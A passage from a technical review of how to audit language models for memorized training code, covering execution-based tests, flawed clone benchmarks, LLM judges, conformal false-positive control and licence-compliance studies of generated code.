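The example also barely qualifies as a clone. The original raises an error for an unknown city, while the generated version returns zero. If the agent had replaced one of the matching tests with a test of another unknown city, the similarity would have been 0.7 and the function would not have counted as a clone.

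### How common functional memorization is

Between 0.3 and 3.4 percent of the selected functions met all three conditions:

| Model | Functionally memorized |
|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 1.0% to 3.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.7% to 2.8% |
| StarCoder 15B and CrystalCoder 7B | 0.3% to 0.5% |

For OLMo 3 32B, the rate was highest for Rust and C (3.4 percent) and half as high for Java and Go. On the C functions, the reference model wrote an equivalent version 6.3 percent of the time, and many of these functions would have counted as memorized without the control in the third condition.

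For comparison, the same kind of test with BLEU in place of execution flagged 0.3 to 1.0 percent of the functions as memorized near-verbatim. The two tests mostly flag different functions. For OLMo 3 32B, BLEU missed 92.2 percent of the functions that execution flagged, and 66.9 percent of the functions that BLEU flagged were not functionally equivalent.

Some text matches with low functional similarity are still copies, so the second figure does not mean that two thirds of the text matches were false alarms. One training function, for example, fetches book ratings from Goodreads. The model reproduced the web address, the parameters and the handling of the response, with a BLEU score of 0.88, but replaced the secret access key with a variable. The model's version had a functional similarity of zero, although anyone who compared the two would call it a copy.

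The 92.2 percent figure also depends on one text measure, BLEU, at one threshold, 0.75. Many Type 2 and Type 3 clones score below that threshold too. For example, StarCoder reproduced an encryption function with minor changes, keeping the same library calls and constants. The copy had a BLEU score of only 0.23 but a tree edit similarity of 0.82. A clone detector that normalizes names and tolerates edits might find some of these copies without running the code, so the study probably overstates how many copies can be found only by running it.

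### Cheaper substitutes for execution

Because execution is slow, Meeus and colleagues checked how well the other methods predict its results. They used 4,510 Python functions written by OLMo 3 32B, of which 89 were equivalent to the training function. For each method, they set the threshold so that the false-positive rate was 1 percent:

| Method | True-positive rate |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 29% |
| CodeBLEU | 34% |
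| Tree edit similarity | 30% |
| Embeddings (four models) | 27% to 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge (three prompts) | 45% to 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge (three prompts) | 37% to 68% |

CodeBLEU and the embeddings were hardly better than plain BLEU, even though the embeddings clearly separated the two outputs in the commission example. The best judge found 68 percent of the equivalent functions, but the test included only 89 of them, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide (58 to 78 percent). This result also comes from only one set of Python functions. On the other sets, the researchers tried only Llama, whose best prompt found between 26 percent (Rust) and 41 percent (Go).

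A judge is most useful as a filter. At this threshold, the best judge would flag about 105 of the 4,510 functions, 61 of them correctly. Running only those 105 would take about four hours of agent time instead of 180, but the audit would miss nearly a third of the equivalent functions.

The comparison treats execution results as the ground truth, which somewhat understates the judges' accuracy. A judge gave the Goodreads function a score of 0.90, which counts as an error because the function's execution score was zero, even though the judge was right that the model had reproduced the logic.

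### The link to semantic duplicates

Functional memorization was more common for functions with many similar versions in the training data. Meeus and colleagues counted two kinds of near-duplicates. Textual ones share many short runs of tokens with the function, while semantic ones have a similar embedding but different text. These are the averages for Python and OLMo 3 32B:

| What the model reproduced | Textual near-duplicates | Semantic near-duplicates |
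|---|---|---|
| The text | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| Only the behaviour | 0.9 | 83.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 13.8 |

The pattern was similar in all five languages. The researchers suggest that developers remove semantic duplicates as well as textual ones before training. The suggestion is plausible, but they did not train a model on data deduplicated this way to see whether it memorized less.

The count of semantic duplicates is also uncertain, because many of the 83 may deal with the same topic without doing the same thing. Two functions counted as duplicates if their embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.9, but the failed attempt at the Rust password function scored 0.92 with the same embedding model.

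### Limits of the study

The rates apply only to functions that the small language model selected. It was instructed to reject homework and programming puzzles, but it accepted some. The Rust password function solves a 2016 puzzle from Advent of Code, an annual programming contest. Another example, which issues speeding tickets with extra leeway on the driver's birthday, matches an exercise on the practice site CodingBat. Many people have published solutions to both, which may explain some of the semantic duplicates. Such cases can still show memorization, but they are weak evidence that models leak a company's confidential logic.

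The choice of reference model is a more serious problem. Midtraining exposed OLMo 3 to the selected functions, but also to much other data that improved its programming. The share of HumanEval exercises it solved rose from 37 to 51 percent. Some functions may therefore count as memorized only because the later model is more skilled. Greater skill can't explain the commission rates, but it might explain a Go function in the study that limits how many requests a program accepts, because that function uses a standard method.

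Matched controls would help separate skill from memory. The auditor would take similar functions that are absent from both models' training data and count how often only the later model writes an equivalent version. That rate would estimate the effect of skill alone. The study has no such control, so its figures may be too high.

They may also be too low, because much of the code came from a collection that OLMo 3 had been trained on before midtraining. The third condition excludes any function that the reference model had memorized by then.

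Execution scores can also exaggerate how well memorized code has been removed from a model. Meeus and colleagues trained OLMo 3 32B to stop reproducing 275 memorized Python functions. The execution scores usually fell faster than BLEU, probably because one altered branch is enough to change a function's output. A model could therefore seem to have stopped reproducing a function while still reproducing most of its logic.

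### The BigCloneBench problem

Many of the published accuracy figures for semantic clone detectors come from BigCloneBench, a collection of more than 8 million pairs of Java functions labelled as clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul argue that researchers have misused it by training and testing semantic detectors on it.

The problem lies in how the pairs were labelled. Human judges looked at one function at a time and decided whether it performed a given task, such as copying a file. A function counted even if the task was only a small part of what it did. A program then paired all the functions that counted for the same task and labelled every pair as clones. For file copying, 3,090 functions produced almost 4.8 million pairs, and nobody checked the pairs themselves. One function labelled as copying a file uploads it to a server.

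Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul examined 406 pairs from the category with the least shared text, which makes up about 95 percent of the supposed clones. They counted a pair as a clone only if both functions had the same main purpose. By this standard, they estimate that 93.9 percent of the category's labels are wrong. The estimate falls to 84.4 percent if every pair on which the two initially disagreed counts as a clone.

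A looser definition would give a lower figure, since many of the pairs share a minor task. But the strict definition is the relevant one for an audit, because sharing a minor task such as copying a file is not evidence that one program derives from the other.

The benchmark is also very unbalanced, with about 8.6 million pairs labelled as clones and only 279,000 labelled as non-clones. A detector that labels every pair a clone has a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 96.9 percent. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 98.4 percent. Some researchers avoid this imbalance by testing on balanced samples, but this does not correct the wrong labels.

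Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul judge that the wrong labels could affect results in 128 of 179 papers that used BigCloneBench. The detectors in those papers may still work, but their scores are poor evidence that they do. The criticism doesn't apply to tests of Type 1 to Type 3 detection, the benchmark's original purpose.

Most alternatives are small. FEMPD, for example, has 1,342 pairs of Java functions that pass each other's tests and that three people have checked by hand. Its criteria are close to the standard an execution-based audit applies.

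### Accuracy and consistency of language-model judges

The wrong labels also affect how to interpret a recent test of language models as clone detectors. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection*, Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested five models (OpenAI's o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral) with four prompts each. Much stronger models are now available, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the sources of error are still relevant.

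On Java solutions to contest problems from the CodeNet collection, o3-mini found 89 percent of the clones with no false positives, for an F1 score of 0.943. With the same prompt, its F1 score was 0.72 lower on BigCloneBench pairs with the same range of text similarity. Zhu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on contest problems does not carry over to open-source software.

Wrong labels may explain much of this drop. Among the BigCloneBench pairs labelled as clones but with less than 60 percent similarity, o3-mini identified at most 9 percent as clones. If only about 6 percent of these pairs are real clones, as Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul's estimate suggests, even a perfect judge would identify only about 6 percent. This comparison is rough because the two studies measure text similarity differently. Llama 3.1 identified more than half of the same pairs as clones, which gives it a higher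 score, but its judgements may well be less accurate.

The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. On the CodeNet pairs, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score ranged from 0.35 to 0.83 depending on the prompt. The prompt asking whether the two programs solve the same problem with the same inputs and outputs was the best for o3-mini and the worst for Mistral. An auditor should therefore test the exact combination of model and prompt on pairs with known answers.

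Zhu and colleagues also asked each question five times. With o3-mini, more than 90 percent of the answers stayed the same in all five runs, and the two GPT-4o models were similarly stable in nearly all cases. Mistral's share of unchanged answers fell below 80 percent with one prompt. At least 40 percent of Llama 3.1's answers had changed by the fifth run, and about 80 percent had changed with its worst prompt.

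Even so, no model's F1 score varied by more than about 0.03 on average between runs, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Some inconsistency is therefore acceptable in an audit that estimates a rate over thousands of functions. But before claiming that a model copied a particular function, an auditor should repeat the question several times and then run the code.

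## False positives and how thresholds are set

A false alarm can occur because the detector matched two fragments that are not similar, or because the fragments are similar but the model did not memorize the source. A better detector prevents only the first kind.

### Similar code without memorization

Boilerplate is a common cause of misleading matches. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) uses OLMo 2 1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, to repeat the deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues. Given the first 25 tokens of a training document, the model often reproduced the next 25 exactly, especially if they were part of a licence notice. Like the notices that CodeParrot reproduced, these appear in so many files that a match can't be traced to any one of them.

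Standard algorithms have few natural versions. A programmer who knows Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers may well write this:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
```

An interface can also dictate the code. A Python object that works with the `with` statement must have methods called `__enter__` and `__exit__`, and `__exit__` must accept three details about any error:

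```python
def __enter__(self):
    return self

def __exit__(self, exc_type, exc_value, traceback):
    self.close()
```

Two programmers who each need to close a connection will probably write almost exactly these lines.

Repetitive text is predictable even if nobody has written it before. In an informal check, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "green pizza telescope" over and over, and the model assigned a high probability to further repetitions.

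A model's output can match its training data because the prompt contained the same text. Researchers asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 newer ones. It repeated 70.1 percent of the training passages and 70.6 percent of the newer ones exactly. Anyone who had tested only the training passages could have mistaken this copying from the prompt for extraction of training data.

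Copying from the prompt is sometimes harder to notice. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if an automated search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version of this test on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token quotation from Wayne Gretzky. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. That prompt contained several words of the remark.

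### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision depends on how common real copies are. If b is the base rate, the share of items that are real copies, then:

precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The best judge tested by Meeus and colleagues had a TPR of 68 percent at an FPR of 1 percent, on a set of functions with a base rate of 1.97 percent. The table applies these error rates to 100,000 outputs, first with that base rate and then with a lower one:

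| Base rate | Real copies | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97% | 1,970 | 1,340 | 980 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 68 | 999 | 6% |

The judge is equally accurate in both rows, but in the second row about 15 of every 16 flags are wrong. To reach 90 percent precision at that base rate, the judge would need an FPR of about 0.0076 percent, or one false flag per 13,000 items that are not copies. The test set of 4,510 functions is too small to measure such a low rate.

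An auditor who wants only the overall rate of copying, and does not need to identify the copies, can correct for the errors:

estimated base rate = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the second row, the judge flags 1.067 percent of the outputs, and the formula gives the correct base rate of 0.1 percent. If the true FPR were 1.05 percent instead of 1 percent, the same share of flagged outputs would imply a base rate of only about 0.025 percent. When copies are rare, a small error in the FPR can change the estimate fourfold.

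False matches are more likely in a search through a large corpus, because the search may compare each output with millions of files, whereas the judge compared it with a single function. If an unrelated file matches with a probability of one in a million, an output compared with 5 million such files gets five false matches on average. If the matches are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99 percent. An error rate measured on pairs is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate of a search.

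Precision is also low in practice. In *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection*, Chochlov, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested clone detectors on a large private collection of commercial code. Their system finds candidate pairs by vector search. The best single model, CodeT5+ 110M, found 552 true clones with a precision of 39.71 percent, which implies that about 840 of its roughly 1,390 candidate pairs were false positives. Combining the results of two models raised the best precision to 46.91 percent.

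These are small models, and a stronger judge could remove many of the wrong pairs. Even then, an auditor should measure precision on the kind of code under audit, because CodeT5+ 110M had produced only mixed results on public test sets. The 46.91 percent also concerns only whether two functions are clones. If the functions came from a language model, some true clones would still be standard algorithms or boilerplate.

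### Matched controls and the conformal test

Cooper and colleagues set their threshold with text that the model cannot have memorized. The method, which they call a conformal test, has six steps:

1. Choose the candidates, which are passages that are known or suspected to be in the training data.
2. Collect N matched controls. These come from the same kind of source and have the same format and length, but neither they nor any near-duplicates are in the training data.
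3. Choose a target false-positive rate α, and fix the model, the prompts, the sampling settings and the score. This has to happen before anyone sees the scores.
4. Score the controls. The usual score is the probability that the model generates the passage when prompted with the text before it.
5. Score each candidate s in the same way and calculate its conformal p-value.
6. If the p-value is at most α, conclude that the model memorized the candidate. Otherwise, draw no conclusion.

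The p-value shows how unusual the candidate's score would be for a control:

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

The same rule can be written as a threshold. Let K be α × (N + 1), rounded down. A candidate passes if it scores higher than the K-th highest-scoring control.

Suppose an auditor has 19 controls and sets α to 10 percent. The five highest control scores are 0.004, 0.0006, 0.0001, 0.00002 and 0.000003. K is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the threshold is the second-highest score, 0.0006. Four candidates give these results:

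| Candidate | Score | Controls at least as high | p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% | Memorized |
| B | 0.001 | 1 | 2/20 = 10% | Memorized |
| C | 0.0006 | 2 | 3/20 = 15% | None |
| D | 0.00005 | 3 | 4/20 = 20% | None |

Candidate C fails because a tie counts against it. With α at 5 percent, only A would pass. With α at 1 percent, K would be zero and no candidate could pass, however high its score. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so a false-positive rate of 1 percent requires at least 99 controls, and 0.1 percent requires at least 999.

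To see why the guarantee holds, suppose a candidate is not in the training data and the auditor selected it in the same way as the controls. It is then effectively one more control, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores. It passes only if its score ranks in the top K, and the chance of this is at most K/(N + 1), which is never more than α.

The argument holds however the scores are distributed, and the scores need not be probabilities. An auditor who cannot see a model's probabilities could instead use the BLEU score between the model's continuation and the real one, provided that candidates and controls go through the same procedure.

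The controls account for misleading matches without a special rule for each cause. If the model is prompted to repeat a passage, the controls score as high as the candidates, so the threshold rises and almost nothing passes. The same happens with counting and other repetitive text. But for standard algorithms, the controls have to include functions that are just as standard. Business code would be a poor control for `gcd` because it is much harder for the model to predict.

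### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee limits the false-positive rate but not the share of claims that are wrong. An auditor who tests 5,000 passages that are not in the training data at α = 0.1 percent should expect about five false claims. With 5,000 controls, an auditor can keep the chance of even one false claim below 5 percent for at most 250 candidate passages.

Limiting the expected share of false claims among all claims is usually more practical, and it addresses the base-rate problem directly. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, does this by sorting the p-values of all J candidates from lowest to highest and finding the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most r × δ / J, where δ is the acceptable share of false claims. The auditor then accepts the first r candidates. Cooper and colleagues discuss this option but do not test it. The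 procedure would require a score without ties, which rules out the common practice of sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens, because many passages then score exactly zero.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and α at 0.1 percent, the actual false-positive rate is between 0.032 and 0.205 percent for 95 percent of these sets. It exceeds α for 44 percent of them.

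The threshold is reliable only if the controls closely match the candidates. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the real false-positive rate can exceed α. If some controls are in the training data, the threshold is too high and the test misses memorized passages. In the example, suppose the control that scored 0.004 quotes an old article. Without it, 18 controls remain, and candidate B's p-value falls from 10 percent to 1/19, or 5.3 percent.

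Good controls do not always exist. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so an auditor would have to use recent mysteries by other writers and say so in the report. The test also doesn't measure how many copies it misses, since the model may still have memorized a passage that fails the test.

### Results for short and long passages

The Wikipedia test of OLMo 2 32B by Cooper and colleagues, with its 10-token continuations, used 5,000 training passages and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The researchers also ran it with 50-token continuations. In both versions, the model always chose the most likely token:

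| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

To calculate the floor, add one to the number of controls the model reproduced and divide by 5,001. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced one control, which gives a floor of 0.04 percent. This is an overestimate, because that control turned out to contain older text. At a length of one token, the model predicted the token correctly for 65 percent of the training passages and 58 percent of the controls, so almost all of its success came from ordinary prediction.

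After controlling for false positives, the researchers found more memorization with the 50-token test than with the 10-token test, even though the model reproduced ten times as many passages in full at 10 tokens. They scored the passages by probability and set the false-positive rate to about 0.1 percent at both lengths. Because many controls were easy to predict at 10 tokens, a continuation of that length needed a probability above 0.95 to pass, compared with about 0.000009 at 50 tokens. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers counted 1.06 percent of the passages as memorized at 10 tokens and 2.64 percent at 50.

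A few bad controls can greatly change the measured rate of memorization. Twelve of the 5,000 control entries from 2024 contained text from before the cutoff. At the strictest setting, where a candidate must outscore every control, removing these twelve raised the rate from 0.44 to 3.06 percent.

### Memorized but not extractable

For a single book, there is no population of passages to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues used a different version of the method. They compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1's training data, with *The Secret of Secrets*, a 2025 novel by the same author. They scored every overlapping 50-token passage in both books, then checked the newer book's highest-scoring passages and removed those that came from older texts. They set the threshold at the highest remaining score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

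For Llama 3.1 70B, this threshold was 10⁻²¹, and the passages above it make up the 68.5 percent of the novel that counts as memorized. A model would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 percent chance of producing a passage at the threshold, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

The researchers therefore call a passage extractable only if the model is also 95 percent likely to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. They set that number at 100,000, which requires a probability of about 0.00003 per attempt. Allowing up to five token edits per passage raises the extractable share of the book from 12.3 to 18.7 percent. The 12.3 percent figure is more useful for judging what users will see, while the 68.5 percent figure is relevant to whether the model's weights hold information about the text.

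This version of the test has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because the passages overlap and the threshold comes from one book. But the result does not depend much on the exact threshold. Even with a threshold 100,000 times higher, the passages above it cover 55.6 percent of the novel.

The method does not flag every book in the training data. With matched controls by the same authors, 53.3 percent of passages from *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent from *We Were Eight Years in Power* exceeded the threshold, but only one passage from the thriller *Killer Instinct* did.

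### Is extraction evidence of memorization?

Some researchers doubt that extracting a training sequence from a model proves the model memorized it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model can answer an addition problem it has never seen. They trained models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on web text cut into 64-token sequences, after removing duplicates. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the share they could complete fell until it nearly matched the share for unseen sequences. They conclude that, at that point, generalization explained all the successful extractions.

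Liu and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately make a model complete a text that its training data does not contain word for word. They took recent texts that the models could not have seen and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing half the tokens with random ones. After further training on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original word for word, although a search of the training data for long exact matches would have found nothing.

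Cooper and colleagues reply that they count near-duplicates of training text as training data, and that neither group removed these from the text it treated as unseen. They add that a negative result for one extraction method does not undermine a calibrated result from another.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that extraction is unreliable, but Liu and colleagues hardly make that claim. They searched for the sources of a random sample of the completed passages and found near-duplicates for every one. They also report that the passages a model can complete are mostly in its training data. They mainly object to defining training data by exact overlap, and the two groups agree on that point. The damaged copies are also best regarded as training data that an exact search cannot detect.

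Near-duplicates are a weaker objection to Morris and colleagues, who started from a collection that its developers had already deduplicated and then removed more duplicates. Some near-duplicates may have remained, but their comparison of training text with unseen text is a matched comparison, and if both have the same extraction rate, the conformal test would not support a claim of memorization either.

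The difference lies in the models and data. The much larger OLMo 2 32B reproduced 0.74 percent of the 50-token training passages but only 0.02 percent of the controls (one of 5,000), and generalization cannot explain that gap. Morris and colleagues' conclusion seems right for small models trained on large, deduplicated datasets, but it does not hold for extraction in general.

### Choosing which errors to accept

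An auditor can make a test stricter by requiring longer passages, allowing fewer edits or raising the threshold. Each change removes some false alarms but misses some real copies:

| Change | False alarms avoided | Copies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Longer minimum passage | Stock phrases, short standard functions | Passwords, short copied functions |
| Smaller edit tolerance | Independent code with the same structure | Renamed and lightly edited copies |
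| Higher score threshold | Predictable text | Memorized text that the model seldom produces |

The cost of a strict threshold can be large. Cooper and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 32B with sampling from all tokens and without the twelve bad controls. These are the results for 50-token continuations at three target false-positive rates:

| Target false-positive rate | Training passages flagged | After subtracting the false-positive rate |
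|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 12.4% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 33.2% | 23.2% |

The strictest setting misses most of the memorization that the loosest one detects. But predictability alone could account for 30 percent of the flags at the loosest setting, compared with about 2 percent at the strictest. All of these candidates were known training data. The share of wrong flags would be much higher in an audit where most candidates were not in the training data.

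Using longer passages does not always mean missing more copies. If the auditor can see the model's probabilities, longer passages allow a lower threshold, which is why the 50-token test found more memorization than the 10-token test. An auditor who has only the model's outputs does not get this benefit, because long exact matches are rarer than short ones.

The right balance between false alarms and missed copies depends on how long a flag takes to check and how much work a missed copy causes later. If a check takes five minutes and a missed copy causes 500 minutes of work, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real copy is above 1 percent, so even flags with a precision of 6 percent are useful. In the earlier example with 100 copies among 100,000 outputs, checking all 1,067 flags would take about 89 hours and prevent about 567 hours of later work. Missed copies often cause far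 more work than checks for companies that screen code before releasing it, so these companies should prefer false alarms to missed copies.

Before making a public accusation, an auditor should accept more missed copies to avoid false accusations. If a false accusation does 20 times as much harm as a missed copy, the auditor should be more than 95 percent sure before making one. Cooper and colleagues note that memorization research is now often cited in court, and that researchers in the field generally accept more missed cases to make fewer false claims. That is a sensible default for published research, but a company checking its own model for leaked passwords should accept more false alarms to miss fewer leaks.

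Many audits need both settings. The auditor can search with a loose threshold, then apply a strict test to whatever the search finds. The controls must pass through the same search before the test. Otherwise, the auditor would compare candidates chosen for their high similarity with controls chosen at random, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

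## Auditing outputs for licensed code

Open-source licences let anyone reuse code on certain conditions. The most common is attribution, which requires every copy to include the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence text. Reproducing open-source code therefore doesn't necessarily break any rule, but a model's output usually lacks the notice, and the user may not know that it needs one.

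After matching the outputs against a reference corpus, a licence audit has four further steps:

1. Identify the source of the copied code.
2. Find the licence that applies to it.
3. Decide whether the copied part is substantial.
4. Check whether the output came with the notice that the licence requires.

The type of licence determines how serious a missing notice is. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than attribution. Copyleft licences such as the GPL also cover modified versions, so a company that sells closed software may have to replace the copied code or publish its own source code.

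### One snippet under several licences

The first two steps are hard because programmers copy so much code from each other. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) collected 4,187 Python functions from widely copied files that have a licence notice at the top. Half of the functions came from files that occur in at least 54 projects, and one file occurs in 42,476.

An auditor can find the oldest surviving copy of a function and still not know who wrote it. If a model's output matches a function in a GPL project from 2014, an MIT project from 2016 and a 2012 answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the answer is the oldest copy. But whoever posted it may have taken the function from a program that is no longer online. Repository dates are not conclusive either, because moving old code to a new project can give it a new date, and Git, the usual tool for recording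 changes, lets people set dates by hand.

When a model's output matches code published under several licences, picking the most convenient licence is risky. If an MIT-licensed project copied a function from a GPL-licensed one, it may have had no right to offer that function under MIT terms. Until someone has traced where the code came from, the safest course is to report every licence and follow the strictest.

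A file can also have a different licence from its repository. StarCoderData, a large training set for code models, excludes repositories with copyleft licences, but Xu and colleagues still found copyleft code in it, which they attribute mainly to such files. An auditor should therefore read the file's header before relying on the repository's licence.

### A standard for striking similarity

In United States courts, a plaintiff normally proves copying by showing that the copier had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Access is often impossible to prove when the training data is secret, but courts also accept as proof of copying a similarity so striking that it rules out independent creation. LiCoEval, the first benchmark for licence compliance in generated code, uses a measurable version of this striking similarity standard.

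The researchers based their standard on an experiment with WizardCoder, a 15-billion-parameter model with public training data. They took 10,000 functions from that data and 10,000 that were very probably not in it. For each function, they gave WizardCoder the comments at the top of the file, the imports, and the function's name, parameters and description, and had it write the body.

A few of WizardCoder's versions of unseen functions had a similarity of 1, so a high score alone could not rule out independent creation. But the model seldom came close to the original on long unseen functions, and it rarely wrote the same comments. Xu and colleagues therefore call an output strikingly similar only if it meets all four of these conditions:

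- The body of the original function has more than 10 lines.
- The original has a cyclomatic complexity above 3. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1.
- The two bodies have a similarity above 0.6 on at least one of three measures (BLEU, Jaccard similarity and edit similarity).
- They share at least one identical comment.

The five-line `mean_positive` could never meet this standard, however exactly a model copied it.

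Of the 10,000 training functions, 24 met the standard, and none of the unseen ones did. In a second test with 20,000 new functions, the standard flagged 31 of WizardCoder's outputs and 2 from another model, Poro 34B. All 33 came from the training data. With no false positives in 10,000 trials, the standard's actual false-positive rate for WizardCoder is probably below 0.03 percent, about a tenth of the 0.31 percent of training functions that it flagged.

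However, the rate may be higher for standard code. To make sure the unseen functions really were unseen, the researchers removed any that resembled the training data even slightly, with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.2. This also removed functions that most programmers write in much the same way. The remaining ones are probably harder to reproduce by chance than the training functions, which makes them poor matched controls.

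Five developers and three intellectual property lawyers reviewed the 33 flagged pairs without knowing where the code came from. The average reviewer judged that 32 of the pairs could not have been written independently. But the set contained no independently written pairs, so the review does not show whether the experts would have recognized one.

The researchers acknowledge that their standard probably misses many copies. If a model copies a long function word for word but leaves out the comments, the copy doesn't meet the standard.

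### Licence answers from 14 models

For the benchmark itself, the researchers had 14 models write the bodies of the 4,187 functions. Whenever an output was strikingly similar to the original, they asked the model for the licence. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Strikingly similar outputs | Correct licence | Correct licence for copyleft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 73% | 0 of 4 |
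| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 69% | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 74% | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 59% | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 (0.48%) | 95% | no cases |
| StarCoder2 15B | 13 (0.31%) | 23% | no cases |
| GLM-4 9B | 0 | no cases | no cases |

The percentages in the second column do not apply to ordinary use, because the models received everything except the function body, and the functions came from some of the most widely copied files in open-source software. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to current assistants. However, the overlap that *E2E-SWE* measured in newer Anthropic models suggests the problem has not disappeared.

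GPT-4o named the right licence for 85 percent of the permissively licensed functions it reproduced. Apache 2.0 covers 62 percent of the functions in the benchmark and about 84 percent of those with a permissive licence. If the permissively licensed functions GPT-4o reproduced have a similar mix of licences, a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would do about as well.

A model that always guessed a common permissive licence would also be wrong about every copyleft function. Across all 14 models, only 2 of 25 answers about copyleft code were correct. Xu and colleagues suspect that some developers filter out mentions of copyleft licences. The results fit both explanations, but guessing is the simpler one.

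The benchmark's combined score is not a good way to rank models. Accuracy on copyleft code makes up four sevenths of the score, and a model with no copyleft cases gets full marks for that part. StarCoder2 therefore scores 0.78 and GPT-4o only 0.385, although GPT-4o named the right licence three times as often.

StarCoder2 had no copyleft cases among its 13 strikingly similar outputs. The researchers suggest this is because its developers had checked the licence of each file in its training data. That may be true, but 13 outputs are weak evidence for it. Across all the models, only 25 of the 435 strikingly similar outputs were copyleft functions. At that rate, a model with 13 such outputs would have no copyleft cases almost half the time by chance.

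### Higher rates from looser tests

*Insights and Analysis of Open-source License Violation Risks in LLMs Generated Code* (2025) reports far more copying. The researchers had nine models generate 135,000 Python fragments and used clone detection to trace them to open-source repositories. Among fragments longer than six lines, cloned code appeared in 68.5 percent of the 43,130 written from a task description and 60.9 percent of the 65,900 written from a method signature. CodeParrot and the CodeGen models had the highest rates, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest.

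These rates are about 30 times the highest one in LiCoEval. Different definitions probably explain most of the difference, since here a fragment counts if any segment of it is a clone. The rates also need a baseline before anyone can treat them as rates of copying.

The study also reports that 81.8 percent of the generated files carry a risk of violating a licence. This figure depends heavily on the finding that 92.7 percent of the files written from descriptions had no licence declaration. But a model seldom adds a declaration to a short piece of code, whether or not it has copied anything, and a missing declaration breaches a licence only if the output contains code that the licence covers.

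The researchers collected 229 GitHub files that language models had written and found cloned segments in 136 of them (59 percent). Only 38 files (17 percent) had Type 1 or Type 2 clones. The researchers judged 30 files to be at risk of violating a licence and reported the problems to the developers, eight of whom had replied by publication.

In *Studying Memorization of Large Language Models Using Answers to Stack Overflow Questions*, Caspari, Trautsch and colleagues (2025) asked models questions from Stack Overflow, some of which had been in the training data and some of which had not. They measured how much the answers overlapped with the site's accepted answers and with other text on the internet. Many of the answers were partly "collages" of existing material, whether or not the model had seen the question before.

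If the models were mainly recalling the page that contained the question, the overlap should be larger for questions they had seen. They must instead have drawn on other pages or used common wording. Both probably happened, since the researchers found that many of the matching snippets were common phrases or code that copyright does not protect. These snippets would fail the third step of a licence audit, even if the model had learned them from a licensed source.

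Caspari and colleagues also report clear evidence that copyright violations happen, and consider them likely when people use the models on a large scale. But an overlap alone does not establish a violation.

### Searching the web for the source

If the training data is secret, an auditor can search the web for the source of each output. Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues (2025), in *CodeGenLink*, automated this search in an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. It works in four steps:

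1. A language model with web search suggests pages that may contain the generated code.
2. The tool extracts the code from those pages.
3. It compares each piece with the generated code, using a clone detector, a text similarity score or both, and discards links below a threshold.
4. It looks for a licence in the repository's metadata or licence file, in the website's general terms, or in the text of the page.

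In a test on 201 Java and Python tasks, the search returned 541 links, but two reviewers considered only 43 highly relevant to the generated code. Those 43 links covered 37 tasks, or 18 percent, even though the researchers had chosen half of the tasks because an earlier study had found relevant links for them.

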